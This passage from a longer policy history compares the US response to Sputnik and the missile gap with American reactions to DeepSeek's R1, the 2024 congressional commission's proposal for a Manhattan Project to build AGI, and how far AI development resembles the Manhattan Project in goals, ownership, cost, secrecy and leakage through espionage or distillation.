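Americans soon worried more about missiles than about the satellite. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection by Bird and Bird, brings together the intelligence forecasts that supported this fear. In November 1957 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it hurried. The United States planned to have 65 in 1961.

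By February 1960 the agencies had become more cautious and had started to count launchers, since a missile without one cannot be fired. Their forecasts were still far too high:

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

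Democrats used the gap against Eisenhower's Republican administration before the 1960 election. In January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson chaired a hostile hearing at which Allen Dulles had to explain why the forecasts had come down. John F. Kennedy, who became the party's presidential candidate, blamed the administration for letting the Soviet Union get ahead.

Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he couldn't publicly say why. Some of his best evidence came from the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and from a radar in Turkey that tracked missile tests. He told nobody in Congress about either. Many Democrats had heard only the Air Force's figures, so when Eisenhower denied the gap, they assumed he was misinformed or dishonest.

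Satellite photographs settled the question. In August 1960 the first fully successful mission of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Over the following year, analysts found that many of the suspected missile bases were not missile bases, or that construction had barely started. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing.

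In September 1961 every intelligence agency except the Air Force's agreed on a new estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet missile launchers. The United States was ahead in missiles by then, and probably had been since 1959. Eisenhower had approved Corona in February 1958, the same month ARPA opened. Few people knew Corona existed, but it was arguably the most useful thing the government bought in the months after Sputnik.

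### How the error arose

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. In July 1955 American officers at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force analysts thought the Soviet Union must have about twice as many, and the official estimate soon forecast 500 within a few years. CIA economists then worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten as the forecast assumed.

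The bomber forecast was already proving wrong when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Analysts replaced it with a forecast of 500 ICBMs, for which, according to Kaplan, they had no solid evidence. They believed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, had calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and saw no reason to revise that belief when the bombers did not appear.

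Early evidence suggested the forecast was wrong. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had test-fired only six ICBMs, and Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, thought a new missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive and former Air Force officer, concluded that the CIA must be missing tests. He persuaded Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, to take the matter to Dulles and then to Eisenhower. An official committee investigated and found no missing tests. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles.

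CIA analysts also estimated that a force of 500 ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no trace of such an effort. But without photographs of every possible site, they could not prove that the missiles didn't exist. Officers in Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, argued that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, which meant that a failure to find any could not count as evidence against the threat.

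Budget interests also affected the estimates. The Air Force wanted a large missile fleet and gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest, about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. The CIA distrusted the low estimates partly because of this competition, but they were the most accurate.

Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA had no missile fleet to pay for and its forecasts were also far too high. Its most important mistake was a technical one about the SS-6, the rocket that launched Sputnik. The Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6, so analysts expected it to deploy the rocket widely. But the SS-6 made a poor weapon, because its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each launch site needed enormous facilities. The Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location and waited for better missiles.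 Americans had taken an impressive demonstration as evidence of a large arsenal, although the features that made the SS-6 good at launching satellites were of little use in a war.

Careful analysts outside the government made the same mistake because they had seen only one set of numbers. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks of different sizes. They considered 150 missiles a generously low assumption, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

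### What the scare cost and what it gained

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 as he flew over the country to photograph suspected missile bases. According to the CIA's own history, the missile-gap controversy was directly responsible for the flight, which ended U-2 missions over the Soviet Union just when the US government most needed them.

The foreword to the 1976 edition of the Gaither report describes a larger harm. It says that the government eventually followed only one part of the panel's advice, to build more nuclear weapons, and that this led to "a dynamic arms competition" rather than stability. The congressional committee that published the foreword wanted readers to be sceptical of officials, who were again warning of Soviet superiority in 1976. The Soviet Union also had reasons to build missiles that were unrelated to American fears. Still, Bird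 and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government started or sped up at the same time after 1957, and they say the corrected estimate of 1961 made a more rational defence budget possible.

Still, the alarm had a real basis. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM in August 1957, before the United States had a working one, and Sputnik showed everyone that the rocket was powerful enough to reach American cities. Penkovsky, who called the missile gap a hoax, also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles eventually. The forecasters were right about the kind of threat but badly wrong about its timing and size.

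Historians have credited the scare with lasting gains. The Senate's history page, in a copy on Time.Graphics, links the education act to the growth in college enrollment from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, and credits the act's loans for many of those students' degrees. The act can't explain all of that growth, because the baby boomers reached college age in the same decade. But the House had blocked earlier education bills for years and then passed this one within eleven months of Sputnik, which is strong evidence that the launch made a difference. ARPA helped to found materials science as a university field by funding laboratories at Cornell, the University of Pennsylvania and Northwestern from 1960, and NASA went on to land people on the Moon.

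Whether the scare was useful therefore depends on which part of it is meant. The embarrassment of coming second was enough to justify better science teaching and a space agency. The missile gap added a false estimate of Soviet missiles, which mainly helped people who wanted more weapons. The two parts are hard to separate in practice, because Congress passed the education act in the year when the missile forecasts were highest, and frightened politicians do not keep their reasons separate. Still, the act's provisions did not depend on the Soviet Union having 500 missiles.

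### Malik's objection

Some critics of Andreessen's phrase accept that Sputnik was a turning point but deny that R1 was comparable. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, a column for the *Observer*, argued that the comparison "reveals less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses". Sputnik was the first satellite, and it led to Apollo. R1 was roughly as capable as existing models, and Malik thought its real effect was on the economics of AI, because it was cheap and open. He wrote that if an American university team had built it, people would most likely have celebrated it without the global tumult.

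Malik is probably right about the university, since investors had reacted calmly to Meta's Llama 3.1. But he draws too sharp a contrast with 1957. Americans then also mistook one public success for a general lead, and many kept believing in that lead for four years after it should have been in doubt. American anxieties are therefore a similarity between the two cases, and calling R1 a Sputnik moment may be a better comparison than people intend, because the reaction to Sputnik included a large overestimate of the Soviet Union.

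The two cases differ more in how easily people could correct the mistake. Anyone could download R1 and test it on the day it came out, whereas the US government had to invent a new kind of satellite to count Soviet missiles. But outsiders in 2025 could not check how many chips DeepSeek owned or how much it had really spent, and people made their wildest guesses about those two numbers.

### Which lessons carry over

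The history of 1957 and 1958 suggests that a foreign success can lead to public funding that years of ordinary argument failed to secure. It also suggests that fear can grow far beyond what the evidence justifies, especially when the evidence is secret and the people interpreting it have budgets to defend. Both lessons are about how governments and voters behave, so they don't depend on rockets and language models being alike.

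The government responded to Sputnik mainly with public money and new or enlarged public institutions, so this history does not support the idea that a country that has fallen behind should remove rules to catch up. When the National Security Council discussed the Gaither report, Eisenhower wondered whether such a large programme would force the government to bring back the economic controls he had abolished on taking office in 1953. He disliked the idea because he believed that the economy grew faster without them. A supporter of deregulation could fairly quote him on that, but he had abolished the controls before Sputnik, and he was worried that the response to the Soviet Union might mean more regulation.

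The Gaither panel did suggest that the administration ask Congress to loosen one law, which fixed how the Defense Department was organised. The change was meant to give the defence secretary firmer control of the armed services and their weapons programmes, and it did not concern private companies. The US response to Sputnik does not support dropping safety rules to keep up with China, though there may be other good arguments for doing so.

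## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, two months before Andreessen called R1 a Sputnik moment. Like the Gaither panel of 1957, the commission was a group of outside advisers urging the US government to mobilise against a rival. It gave no figures, whereas the Gaither panel had priced nearly everything it asked for.

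Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted it to watch both China and the executive branch. The commission's 12 members, whom party leaders in Congress appoint, hold hearings, publish a report of about 800 pages each year, and recommend laws. They can't pass laws, spend public money or give orders to the Pentagon, so their recommendations take effect only if Congress or the president acts on them. Congress sometimes takes an interest, and Kuiken says the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a biotechnology bill, came from the commission.

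All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the members considered most important, and the AGI programme comes first. But they voted on the report as a whole, so the result doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. Kuiken, a former aide to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, proposed the idea and worked on it with two other commissioners, Jacob Helberg and Cliff Sims.

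### What the commission asked for

The commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The race was to reach AGI before China. "Acquiring" is a government purchasing term that can cover something a private company has built. The programme might therefore have looked more like a very large order placed with a few AI companies than like the secret laboratories of the 1940s. Kuiken similarly told Axios in February 2025 that the government would need contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

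The commission named two instruments. One was "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and an agency can usually commit only what Congress has already provided. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a company deciding whether to build one can't rely on the government as a customer. With multiyear authority, an agency could promise to buy computing power or AI systems for, say, five years. The company could borrow against that promise and start building sooner. The government would take on more of the risk, because it would probably owe the company something even if the technology fell short or a later Congress no longer wanted it.

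The other instrument was a DX rating, the highest label in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the US government move its orders to the front of the queue. The defence secretary would give the rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". A company with a rated contract to build a data centre would pass the rating on to its suppliers when it ordered chips, transformers or cooling equipment. Each supplier would have to fill those orders before its ordinary customers' orders and lower-rated military orders. A priority rating provides no money, although MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that this one would also give AI programmes top funding.

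A DX rating doesn't increase the supply of transformers either. If a factory makes 100 a year and data centres with the rating order 60, all other buyers have to share the remaining 40. The commission did not say which items should get the rating, and its wording could cover almost anything from a chip to a power station. Top priority also helps each order less as more orders receive it.

The recommendation does not specify a budget, a lead agency, safety requirements, who would own the finished system, or how to keep it under human control. On the day the recommendation was published, Tong noted in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission had not offered any specific investment strategies.

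The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commission did not propose a general in charge or a single chain of command, though readers who know about the original Manhattan Project may imagine both. Advisers often leave such details to others, but the same chapter is more precise about smaller matters. It would make the health department responsible for overseeing Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and would have the White House science office draw up a plan for quantum-technology supplies.

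### The commissioners' case

The main argument for the project was the advantage of being first. The technology chapter opens by predicting that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. Helberg told Reuters that this had often happened in history. At a hearing on the report, Kuiken said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024).

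This argument holds only if AGI would give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage and China has a real chance of being first. The commission's own findings on China's chances were fairly reassuring. The chapter reports that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and cloud services, and that it and its allies led in advanced chips. It cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processor chips. Each country had some advantages in data. These findings don't describe an emergency, though a country can sensibly spend money to protect a lead.

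Kuiken answered that the findings might be wrong. When he proposed the programme, he told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

Sputnik gives Kuiken some support, since American analysts had forecast a Soviet satellite but nobody warned Eisenhower that a launch was imminent. But in the missile gap, officials assumed the worst about what they could not see and were wrong for years. Kuiken's assumption is also hard to give up, because a China that is about to surprise everyone looks the same beforehand as one that isn't. The assumption is a good reason for precautions that are useful in either case, such as testing Chinese models quickly and paying for better intelligence, but a weaker reason for a crash programme, which could be expensive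 and dangerous if China turned out not to be racing.

Axios also asked Kuiken about the fear that people could lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether any government could control AGI. Kuiken added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them, but the recommendation doesn't require anyone to confront them before the next stage of the race or specify what discovery would justify slowing down.

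Asked about regulation, Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he thought the Trump administration wanted to unleash American companies but was not "completely allergic to regulations" in a field like AI. The lack of regulation did not worry him yet, and he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead. He treated safety rules as something that could wait and did not use the race as a reason to reject them altogether, though delaying them during a race may have nearly the same effect.

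Both men thought R1's release, about two weeks before the interview, helped their case. Kuiken presented it as the kind of surprise he had warned about. Schriver called its timing "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls. But R1 was a private company's model and roughly followed the existing trend in costs, so it was weak evidence that China had a national programme to build AGI.

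The proposal is also in some tension with the rest of the chapter, which blames some of China's difficulties on inefficient state-directed innovation. The chapter quotes researchers who found that most of China's government investment funds fall short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and bad management. Kuiken could reply that his programme would pay private companies to do the work, as he said Apollo and the Manhattan Project had done. But officials would still have to choose the companies, set the goal and decide when the companies had reached it.

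### Lovely's objections

The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique on the day the report came out. He mainly criticized Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, for telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Nothing in the report showed that China was trying to do so.

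Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the missile gap. He argued that a commission with good evidence for such an important claim would have published it, though he did not rule out that China was racing. Another commissioner, Leland Miller, has since told ChinaTalk that the staff commonly stop members from making claims the evidence can't support. If so, Helberg's claim may be missing from the report because the staff could not find support for it.

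Lovely also objected to the definition of AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all ..." and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that is only as good as people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. The definition looked even stranger in The Washington Times and MeriTalk, which both quoted it with the word "usurp" where the commission's published text has "surpass".

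The contradiction would matter a great deal in a real programme. A company could claim payment under the first half of the definition for a system that matched ordinary professionals, and the government could refuse to pay under the second half because one human expert was still better at one task. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem because everyone could agree on whether a bomb had exploded.

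The technical errors Lovely found are less serious. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed; OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely also quoted a sentence that calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes don't disprove the claim that AGI would change the balance of power, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text. That is worrying in a report whose first recommendation is a national programme to build the technology.

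Supporters of the commission had a good reply to the complaint about evidence. A government with a secret AGI programme would not announce it, so the lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring. The commission also receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, so the public can't rule out that it had evidence. However, Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies makes it less likely that they had already given him proof.

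The silence is also less reassuring if China could easily hide such an effort. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and Chinese companies were short of them. A secret national programme would have had to find its own supply during that shortage, which would have been difficult to conceal completely, though a small research group would be much easier to hide.

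### What China was trying to do

Better evidence appeared over the next two years, some of it from the commission itself, which published a staff paper by the policy analyst Ngor Luong in March 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China has a different theory of how a country wins at AI from that of the leading American laboratories, which spend heavily on computing power in the hope of building transformative systems. China tries to spread AI through its whole economy, especially its factories, and expects the data from that use to improve the next generation of models. The Chinese government made widespread adoption the central principle of its AI policy in August 2025, when it launched the "AI+ Initiative".

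Luong also notes that translators often render *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for "general AI", as "artificial general intelligence". In Chinese documents, the term means AI with broad abilities that need not match human intelligence, and the documents connect it with goals such as raising manufacturing productivity. Someone who reads them only in English could easily conclude that the Chinese government has committed itself to AGI in the American sense.

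If China was racing to build AGI by the American method, it was doing so on a much smaller budget. Luong cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Luong gives a higher estimate for China, $98 billion, in a footnote. In Luong's comparison, the American model trained with the most computation, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

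Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who wanted to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services (Chan, 2026). He added that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about trying to build AGI.

Helberg's claim is most plausible if it is about companies. Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and if one succeeded, the Chinese government could probably take control of the result, whatever its earlier plans had been. But Helberg said that "China" was racing, which suggests a race between governments, and the public evidence from 2026 does not support that.

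Chan did find a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its purpose is to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips. By his account, American restrictions sped it up. They cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chip manufacturer and later stopped China from buying the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips accounted for 41 percent in 2025. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine, though a commercial version is probably years away.

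China's aims may therefore change. Luong considers it an open question whether China chose to concentrate on adoption or lacked the chips to do anything else. If the chip programme succeeds, the Chinese government could enter a race that it can't enter now. Chan and Luong rely mainly on public sources, which can't rule out a secret project. Still, their evidence is much stronger than anything the commission published in 2024.

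Some members of Congress were still alarmed in late 2026, but by China's open-weight AI models. In November a joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that China gives these models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. The committee chairmen compared this to the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Americans bought for years and then had to pay billions of dollars to remove. A crash programme to build AGI would do little to reduce this dependence, because customers choose the Chinese models for being cheap and good enough, and a more powerful American system might be neither cheap nor open.

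### What became of the recommendation

Two years after the recommendation, Congress had not created a Manhattan-style programme to acquire AGI. The executive branch compared the Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but that programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI rather than to acquire AGI.

The commission's 2025 report had ten key recommendations, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* page. Nine are public, and none of them is for an AGI programme. The other is in a classified annex and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, joked that it might be another Manhattan Project, Kuiken told him to look at the annex and then brought up the previous year's AGI proposal. The exchange suggests a connection but doesn't reveal what the annex says.

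In 2025, the commission applied the reasoning behind its AGI proposal to a recommendation on quantum computers, which might one day break the codes protecting most digital communication. It again warned that the first country to succeed could gain an irreversible advantage. It also set a deadline of 2030 and named three fields in which the United States should aim to lead. This time it stated openly that it "presumes" China is racing and is probably hiding its most advanced work. Readers could therefore distinguish evidence from assumption, as Neustadt and May would have advised, whereas in 2024 they had to learn about the assumption from Kuiken's interview.

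Schriver and Kuiken, who had both defended the AGI programme in public, had become chair and vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission by the time its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) does not include the programme in its account of the new recommendations. The commission now wanted companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. It also wanted independent safety assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, though it had asked for no safety assessment of the American AGI programme it proposed in 2024.

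Helberg, who helped write the proposal, joined the Trump administration in 2025 as under secretary of state for economic affairs. This is a senior diplomatic post, but it carries no power to fund a defence programme.

The proposal probably failed partly because many Republicans, who controlled Congress, did not want the government to run AI development. Brian Babin, a Republican congressman, fully accepted the idea of a race, but argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026) that winning it depended on smart policy and "not government control". Others wanted the government to do more, mainly about safety. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wrote in October that Congress and the president were still "far from consensus" on the government's role, and called for a new commission to work out how to respond to the industry's own warnings.

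Private investment had also removed much of the need for public money. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI. Schneider replied that the government had not needed to act, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism handled it for you". He was right about the trend, though he exaggerated the sum, at least for the largest American companies. According to Chan, four of those companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

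Schneider's reply addresses the commission's argument that multiyear contracts would get companies to build faster, but not Kuiken's other argument. Kuiken had told Axios that he wanted the US government to have AGI, but private investors were paying for systems that private companies would own.

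## How closely AI development resembles the Manhattan Project

Congress did not create the AGI programme that the commission proposed, but the Trump administration gave the Manhattan Project's name to AI work already under way. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). He was visiting the national laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a town the wartime project built to enrich uranium. His department also posted online that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

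The commission had used the phrase for a programme it wanted the government to start, whereas Wright used it for a race that private companies were already running, mostly with their own money. He was therefore making a claim about what AI development is like, which anyone can test by comparing it with the original Manhattan Project.

The phrase "Manhattan Project" had already lost much of its meaning by 2013, when Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, complained in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that somebody demanded a new one almost every week, whether for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity or even nutritional supplements (Wellerstein, 2013). He searched Google's collection of digitised books and found that such calls were rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. He thought the name ought to mean more than a big government investment. The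 original was a secret military and industrial effort that ran far over budget and ended with the destruction of two cities, and in his view only a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb would justify another. Some people do think AI poses a threat of that size. Wellerstein's objection doesn't refute them, but it is a reason for them to say whether they want the secrecy and military control as well as the money.

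### The goal and the science

In 2019, when AI was much weaker, Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* listed five differences, two of which concern the technical problem. Physicists had done most of the hard science before the project began in 1942. They understood the atomic nucleus and knew that a large enough quantity of the right material, packed closely enough, would explode. The remaining problems were difficult but clear. Engineers had to separate the rare, easily split form of uranium from the common form, produce enough plutonium, and find a way to detonate the bomb. When the first test bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded.

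AI researchers had no comparable theory of intelligence and did not agree on how to recognise AGI. Martin and Halina concluded that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment in AI than it had been in physics. An article in The National Interest (2025) disputes Wright's parallels, arguing that the bomb resulted from decades of open, government-funded science, which the United States shared with allies such as Britain, and not from three years' work. A government that copied only those three years would leave out the earlier research that the bomb depended on.

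Supporters of the comparison can reply that AI has also had decades of open science, and that what remains is mostly engineering. This argument is stronger now than it was in 2019, because a company can use scaling laws to plan a data centre without a full theory of intelligence, much as engineers built bridges before anyone understood the chemistry of steel.

But scaling laws do not give the project an end point. Groves could calculate how much plutonium a bomb required, and from that how large the reactors had to be. Nobody can say how much computing power AGI requires, partly because people define AGI differently and the methods keep changing. R1, for example, depended on a way of training reasoning models, and OpenAI had first released such models to the public only four months earlier. A government can buy more computing power and expect better models, but it can't yet work out when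 it would reach AGI or how much that would cost.

### Who owns it

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project. Companies such as DuPont built and operated some of its factories, but the government paid for them, owned what they made and decided what to do with it. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and once the country entered the war, as Martin and Halina point out, the government could also bring nearly all the relevant experts into one effort. AI researchers today work for competing companies, and many of them would object strongly if the government sent them to a remote laboratory and forbade them to talk about their work.

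The economic historian Adam Tooze considers ownership the decisive difference (Tooze 2026). The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, and it opened an era of government funding for large-scale university research. AI instead grew out of the technology behind search engines and online advertising. The big technology companies first funded it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. In Tooze's account, the main actors are therefore business people with enormous conflicts of interest, not scientists, soldiers or officials. His newsletter post, *Against historic normalization*, quotes from his *Financial Times* column of 2 October, and an Arabic translation of the column in the newspaper *Al Bayan* sets out the argument at greater length.

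AI would therefore be harder to stop. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping AI in 2026 could. R1 alone wiped about $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a day, and a government order to stop would presumably do far more damage. A president who wanted a pause would have to worry about pensions and bank loans as well as China.

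Outsiders also find the builders' warnings hard to interpret. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talked about existential risk and asked for limits on the pace of development, many people suspected that they wanted rules that would protect their companies from competitors. Private interests shaped the nuclear arms race as well, though the government always owned the bombs. Tooze's column cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and says that the contractors who received much of it worked hard to keep Washington alarmed.

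### The money and the workforce

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime science, told President Roosevelt that the bomb would cost $400 million. According to Wellerstein, the final cost was about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate. That was about 0.9 percent of American output in 1944, which was roughly $220 billion, but the spending was spread over several years. Even if half of it came in the busiest year, the project took less than 0.5 percent of output at its peak.

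The $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 equals about 2 percent of US output, which is a little over $30 trillion a year. That is more than four times the Manhattan Project's largest possible share. The figure overstates how much the companies are spending on a race to AGI, because some of the money will go to data centres abroad and much of what they build will serve ordinary customers. Even after a large correction for this, their spending would still be a larger share of output than the Manhattan Project's.

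These figures overturn one of the five differences. Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, and thought that only a wealthy state, probably in wartime, could give a technical project that much. They expected the whole world might invest a similar amount in AI over several decades. They were right that the wartime money went to one coordinated project, whereas AI companies duplicate each other's work. Yet if the four companies divided the $650 billion equally, each would spend about $160 billion, or 0.5 percent of US output, which is about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project used at its height.

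AI development also resembles the Manhattan Project in how the money is spent. Wellerstein attributes only 4 percent of the project's cost to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory whose physicists people remember. About 80 percent went to Oak Ridge and to Hanford in Washington State, where enormous plants made the uranium and plutonium. AI companies likewise spend far more on chips, buildings and electricity than on researchers' salaries. There is a good case for comparing the two as industrial undertakings rather than as gatherings of geniuses.

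The workforces are less alike. At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed nearly one in a thousand Americans, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. The same share of today's population would be around 310,000 people. AI companies have no single workforce of that kind, and their employees know what they are building.

### Secrecy and the Soviet spies

Wellerstein regards secrecy as the policy that affected everything else in the Manhattan Project. Bush warned Roosevelt that having to defend a budget request before a congressional committee would ruin the project, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Officials turned away members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman, who tried to find out what was using so much labour and material. Later they told a few politicians about the project, who approved further spending and kept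 their colleagues quiet. The project's security officers would have silenced anyone who publicly demanded a Manhattan Project in 1942, as people now do for AI.

Secrecy also caused problems after the war. The US government did not form a committee to consider the bomb's consequences until May 1945, three months before Hiroshima, and the committee consulted only a few people. According to Wellerstein, the United States therefore ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy, and many officials believed there was a single atomic "secret" they could guard for a long time.

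Spies gave the Soviet Union much of the Manhattan Project's bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, went to Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British team and passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist also at Los Alamos, separately gave Soviet agents information about the design. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved Soviet scientists a year or two, a large part of the four years that the American monopoly lasted. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium.

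Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord applies this episode to AI. Some people propose that a leading developer should race ahead in secret and do most of its safety research just before it builds a very powerful system. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the important ideas would leak, and rivals would follow so closely that the leader would have very little time for safety work. This seems a sound use of the history, because it assumes only that determined rivals can steal ideas from a large organisation. AI companies are easier targets than Los Alamos was, since they hire from one another and connect their systems to the internet.

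AI capabilities can also leak through distillation, which has no wartime equivalent. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek showed how well this works when it released six smaller models alongside R1. They were based on models from Alibaba and Meta, and DeepSeek had trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The same method can be used with another company's model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

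Fuchs had to get inside a guarded laboratory, but someone distilling a rival's model may need only a paid account, because the company sells the model's answers. The company can forbid distillation in its terms of service, look for suspicious patterns of use, and hide part of what the model produces. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning and gave competition as one of its reasons. But a company can't hide the answers and still have customers. A government project that never sold access would prevent this kind of copying, which is a reason to adopt the Manhattan Project's secrecy, though the project would still have to worry about spies.

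Distillation also has limits similar to those of espionage. The copying developer needs its own chips, as the Soviet Union needed its own uranium, and it can't imitate an unreleased model. Distillation alone therefore does more to help a follower stay close than to help it overtake. This fits the record since R1, in which Chinese models have stayed some months behind the American frontier. But good engineering would produce the same pattern, so it's unclear from the record how much of the progress came from copying.

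Historians of the early nuclear age disagree about whether secrecy is worth attempting. In one work Hatz reviews, Katja Grace examines the physicist Leo Szilard's prewar efforts to persuade colleagues not to publish their work on fission, and finds that he had limited or ambiguous success. In another, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and weaken the trust that rivals need to cooperate. Wellerstein's account of the wartime committee is a good example of the damage to deliberation.

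### The German bomb

Scientists urged Roosevelt to investigate an atomic bomb because they had good reason to fear a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, Germany had been the centre of modern physics, and outstanding physicists such as Werner Heisenberg had stayed there. The German army started a uranium programme in 1939.

Hitler's bomb project, which Martin and Halina call "a dud", never became a serious attempt to build a bomb. In 1942, the year the United States greatly expanded its own effort, the German army gave up control of the research because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war. German scientists kept experimenting with small reactors but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942.

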